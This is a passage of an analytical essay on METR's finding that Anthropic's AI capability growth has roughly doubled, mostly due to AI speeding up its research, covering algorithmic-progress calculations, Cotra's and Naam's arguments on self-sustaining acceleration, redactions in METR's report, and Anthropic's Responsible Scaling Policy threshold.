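In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated half that. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Earlier surveys and trials also give good reason to expect that such estimates are exaggerated.

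The 80% figure therefore depends mainly on evidence that isn't public. It is also a share of the acceleration, not of all progress, so it excludes any work AI may be doing to maintain the old pace as research gets harder.

### What a 1.9-fold rise means for algorithms

If training compute kept growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration must have come from algorithms (including data). Their rate of improvement must then have risen more than 1.9-fold, because they accounted for only part of the earlier progress.

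The calculation uses growth rates on a logarithmic scale and assumes that index scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute:

rise in algorithmic progress = m + (m − 1) × (growth of compute / growth of algorithms)

Here m is the factor by which capability growth has sped up, and both growth rates are from before the acceleration. With compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, the ratio of the two rates is ln 5 / ln 3, or 1.46. With m at 1.9, algorithms must now be improving 1.9 + 0.9 × 1.46, or about 3.2, times as fast as before.

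| Rise in capability growth | If efficiency was growing 3-fold a year | If efficiency was growing 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 times as fast, now 12-fold a year | 1.9 times as fast, now 71-fold a year |
| 1.9 | 3.2 times as fast, now 34-fold a year | 2.5 times as fast, now 340-fold a year |
| 2.8 | 5.4 times as fast, now 390-fold a year | 4.1 times as fast, now 11,000-fold a year |

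A 34-fold yearly gain is within the range of estimates for followers catching up with the leaders, but a 340-fold gain exceeds the top of Scher's 80% interval for catch-up progress. Anthropic also has no head start comparable to the one followers get from stronger models.

The calculation may be wrong in several ways. The fivefold growth in compute is a trend for the whole field, and Anthropic's may differ. If its compute had grown only 3-fold a year, the rise in the middle row's first case would be 2.8-fold instead of 3.2-fold. More seriously, scores can rise without an equivalent gain in effective compute. If Anthropic got better at training models on the kinds of tasks in its benchmarks, the AECI would rise by many points, but the same methods might do little for other abilities. The conversion would then give a very large gain in efficiency that nobody would find by retraining an old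 model.

Even so, if capability really is growing 1.9 times as fast as before and compute isn't responsible, algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. This is true for any positive rate of growth in compute.

### From algorithms to researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) extends this reasoning to the people who develop the algorithms. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. She starts with a doubling of overall progress, which she thinks requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Her range is lower than the table's because she attributes a larger share of the original growth to algorithms. She then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

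To estimate the research labor behind algorithmic progress, Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1. With the same compute, doubling research effort then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times, so AI would have to multiply the labor of Anthropic's researchers by about 4 to 9.

She then accounts for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the required gain may be about 10-fold, which she describes as every researcher having ten days for each calendar day. That would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

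Cotra points out that her result of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain from the staff polls. The match isn't strong confirmation, because her result depends heavily on how important compute is assumed to be. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as spending at AI companies suggests it might, the required gain is the cube of the speed-up in algorithms instead of the square. Her range of 4 to 9 then becomes 8 to 27, before accounting for research getting harder.

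The speed-up also bears on whether experimental compute is a bottleneck. In the earlier example with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double research effort. If AI has made algorithms improve more than twice as fast on much the same chips, compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as in that example. Using METR's 80% estimate to divide the acceleration, and assuming the 3-fold baseline, AI's effect on algorithmic progress is about 2.2-fold. That is only just above the two-fold limit, and AI may have made experiments less compute-intensive or better chosen, which the formula doesn't allow for. METR's published finding also concerns *training* compute, so faster growth in experimental compute could account for some of the gain.

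### Whether the pace will keep rising

A doubled pace could reflect a one-time boost from AI, after which progress continues at the new rate or gradually slows. It could also be the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

Cotra's article warns that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in one year. In an invented example, the pace doubles again with every further two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth then takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and these periods never add up to more than a year.

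But this result depends entirely on the assumption of repeated doubling. METR's figure of 1.9 compares growth after October 2025 with growth before it. Because the comparison uses a single slope for the whole later period, it can show that the pace changed once, but not that it was still rising at the end. METR does say that it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because of evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

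Even maintaining the new pace could be difficult. If the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, research effort must grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency in the long run. If the baseline was threefold growth a year, research effort would now have to grow 34-fold a year. Human hiring and new chips can't supply that, so AI's contribution would have to grow enormously each year. If it doesn't, the past year's pace won't last.

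Six weeks before METR's report, Ramez Naam, a writer on technology trends, argued that a runaway acceleration wasn't visible. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the pace takes ever more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

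Naam's gap is much wider than the one in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, where the loop would need to be less than twice as strong as estimated. Each index point would need to increase research effort by 15%, compared with an estimated 9%. With the lower estimate of 3%, which allows for experimental compute, the loop would need to be five times as strong, which is at the lower end of Naam's range.

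METR's evidence weakens the part of Naam's case that relies on public data showing no recent acceleration. It has less bearing on his argument about the strength of the feedback loop, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress for a while if AI becomes useful for research over a short period. The growth rate over the next year or two will be much better evidence of the loop's strength than the rate over the past year.

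METR sees a considerable risk that more capable models will speed up progress again. It found no strongly diminishing returns, and no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current one. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for judging METR's claim.

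Mowshowitz also cites Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on research automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast projects more than a year ahead from six months of rapid growth, and the remaining tasks are presumably the hardest for AI.

### Doubts about the measurement

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that there were redactions and list much of the missing evidence in general terms, but some of it was hard to describe at all without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

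Outsiders can therefore see the AECI result but can't check the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's own access was also limited, since it received information through a fairly narrow channel and Anthropic turned down a small number of its data requests.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. METR's staff evidently moved towards a conclusion they had thought unlikely because of the redacted material, which is some evidence for that conclusion, but much weaker than the data itself would be.

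There are reasons to trust METR's independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access to models and let it use them for free. It has also criticised Anthropic before, faulting the company's staff survey and objecting in the same review that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do the whole job.

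Benchmarks add further doubt because they can overstate or understate progress. The AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, which AI companies can train for most easily, so it may overstate improvement in other kinds of work. However, METR found that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

The set of tests also changes. Anthropic based the score for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. abstatisticalconsulting points out in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that all the scores on the new chart had shifted slightly. Small shifts matter more for a ratio of two slopes than for a single score, particularly when the later slope is based on only a few models.

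The baseline may be the weakest part of the 1.9-fold estimate. METR notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than the rate measured over that period, the speed-up falls to about 1.6-fold, even with the same recent data. The confidence interval doesn't cover this possibility, because it describes how precisely the data determine the two slopes, not whether the earlier slope was normal.

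None of these doubts is enough on its own to rule out the acceleration. Even a 1.3-fold acceleration, the low end of METR's informal range, would add nearly four months of progress each year. But starting from the 3-fold baseline, algorithms would then need to improve only about 1.7 times as fast as before, and there would no longer be a case for a tenfold gain in researchers' labor.

### Anthropic's threshold and its own statements

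The exact size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, a model development effort reaches the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation, as opposed to more compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

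Anthropic's public estimates have moved towards that line:

| When | Statement | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Public report on AI's effect on research | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5-fold |
| Before METR's report | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7-fold |
| Early November | Filing for its share sale | "may imminently meet" the threshold |

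A system card is the technical report that a company publishes with a new model. METR's estimate included newer, unreleased models, which Infobae reports as METR's explanation for the rise from 1.7 to 1.9. The rise therefore doesn't show that Anthropic sped up between the two estimates.

The August statement left out some important uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two." Both descriptions are accurate, but "less than two" doesn't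 show how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central judgement, a roughly twofold speed-up mostly due to AI, does seem to meet both conditions. However, the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's is a period when Anthropic may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic sustained a rate even 10% faster in an earlier period, the measured speed-up of 1.9 becomes about 1.7. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would contain the threshold either way.

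Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have hurt Anthropic commercially and might have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

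That is a reasonable argument for keeping training methods secret, but it applies much less to the growth rates or to which earlier period Anthropic takes as its fastest. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks," including where the company stands against its policy. Anthropic could state the baseline, the models included and the resulting ratio without revealing how it trained any of them.
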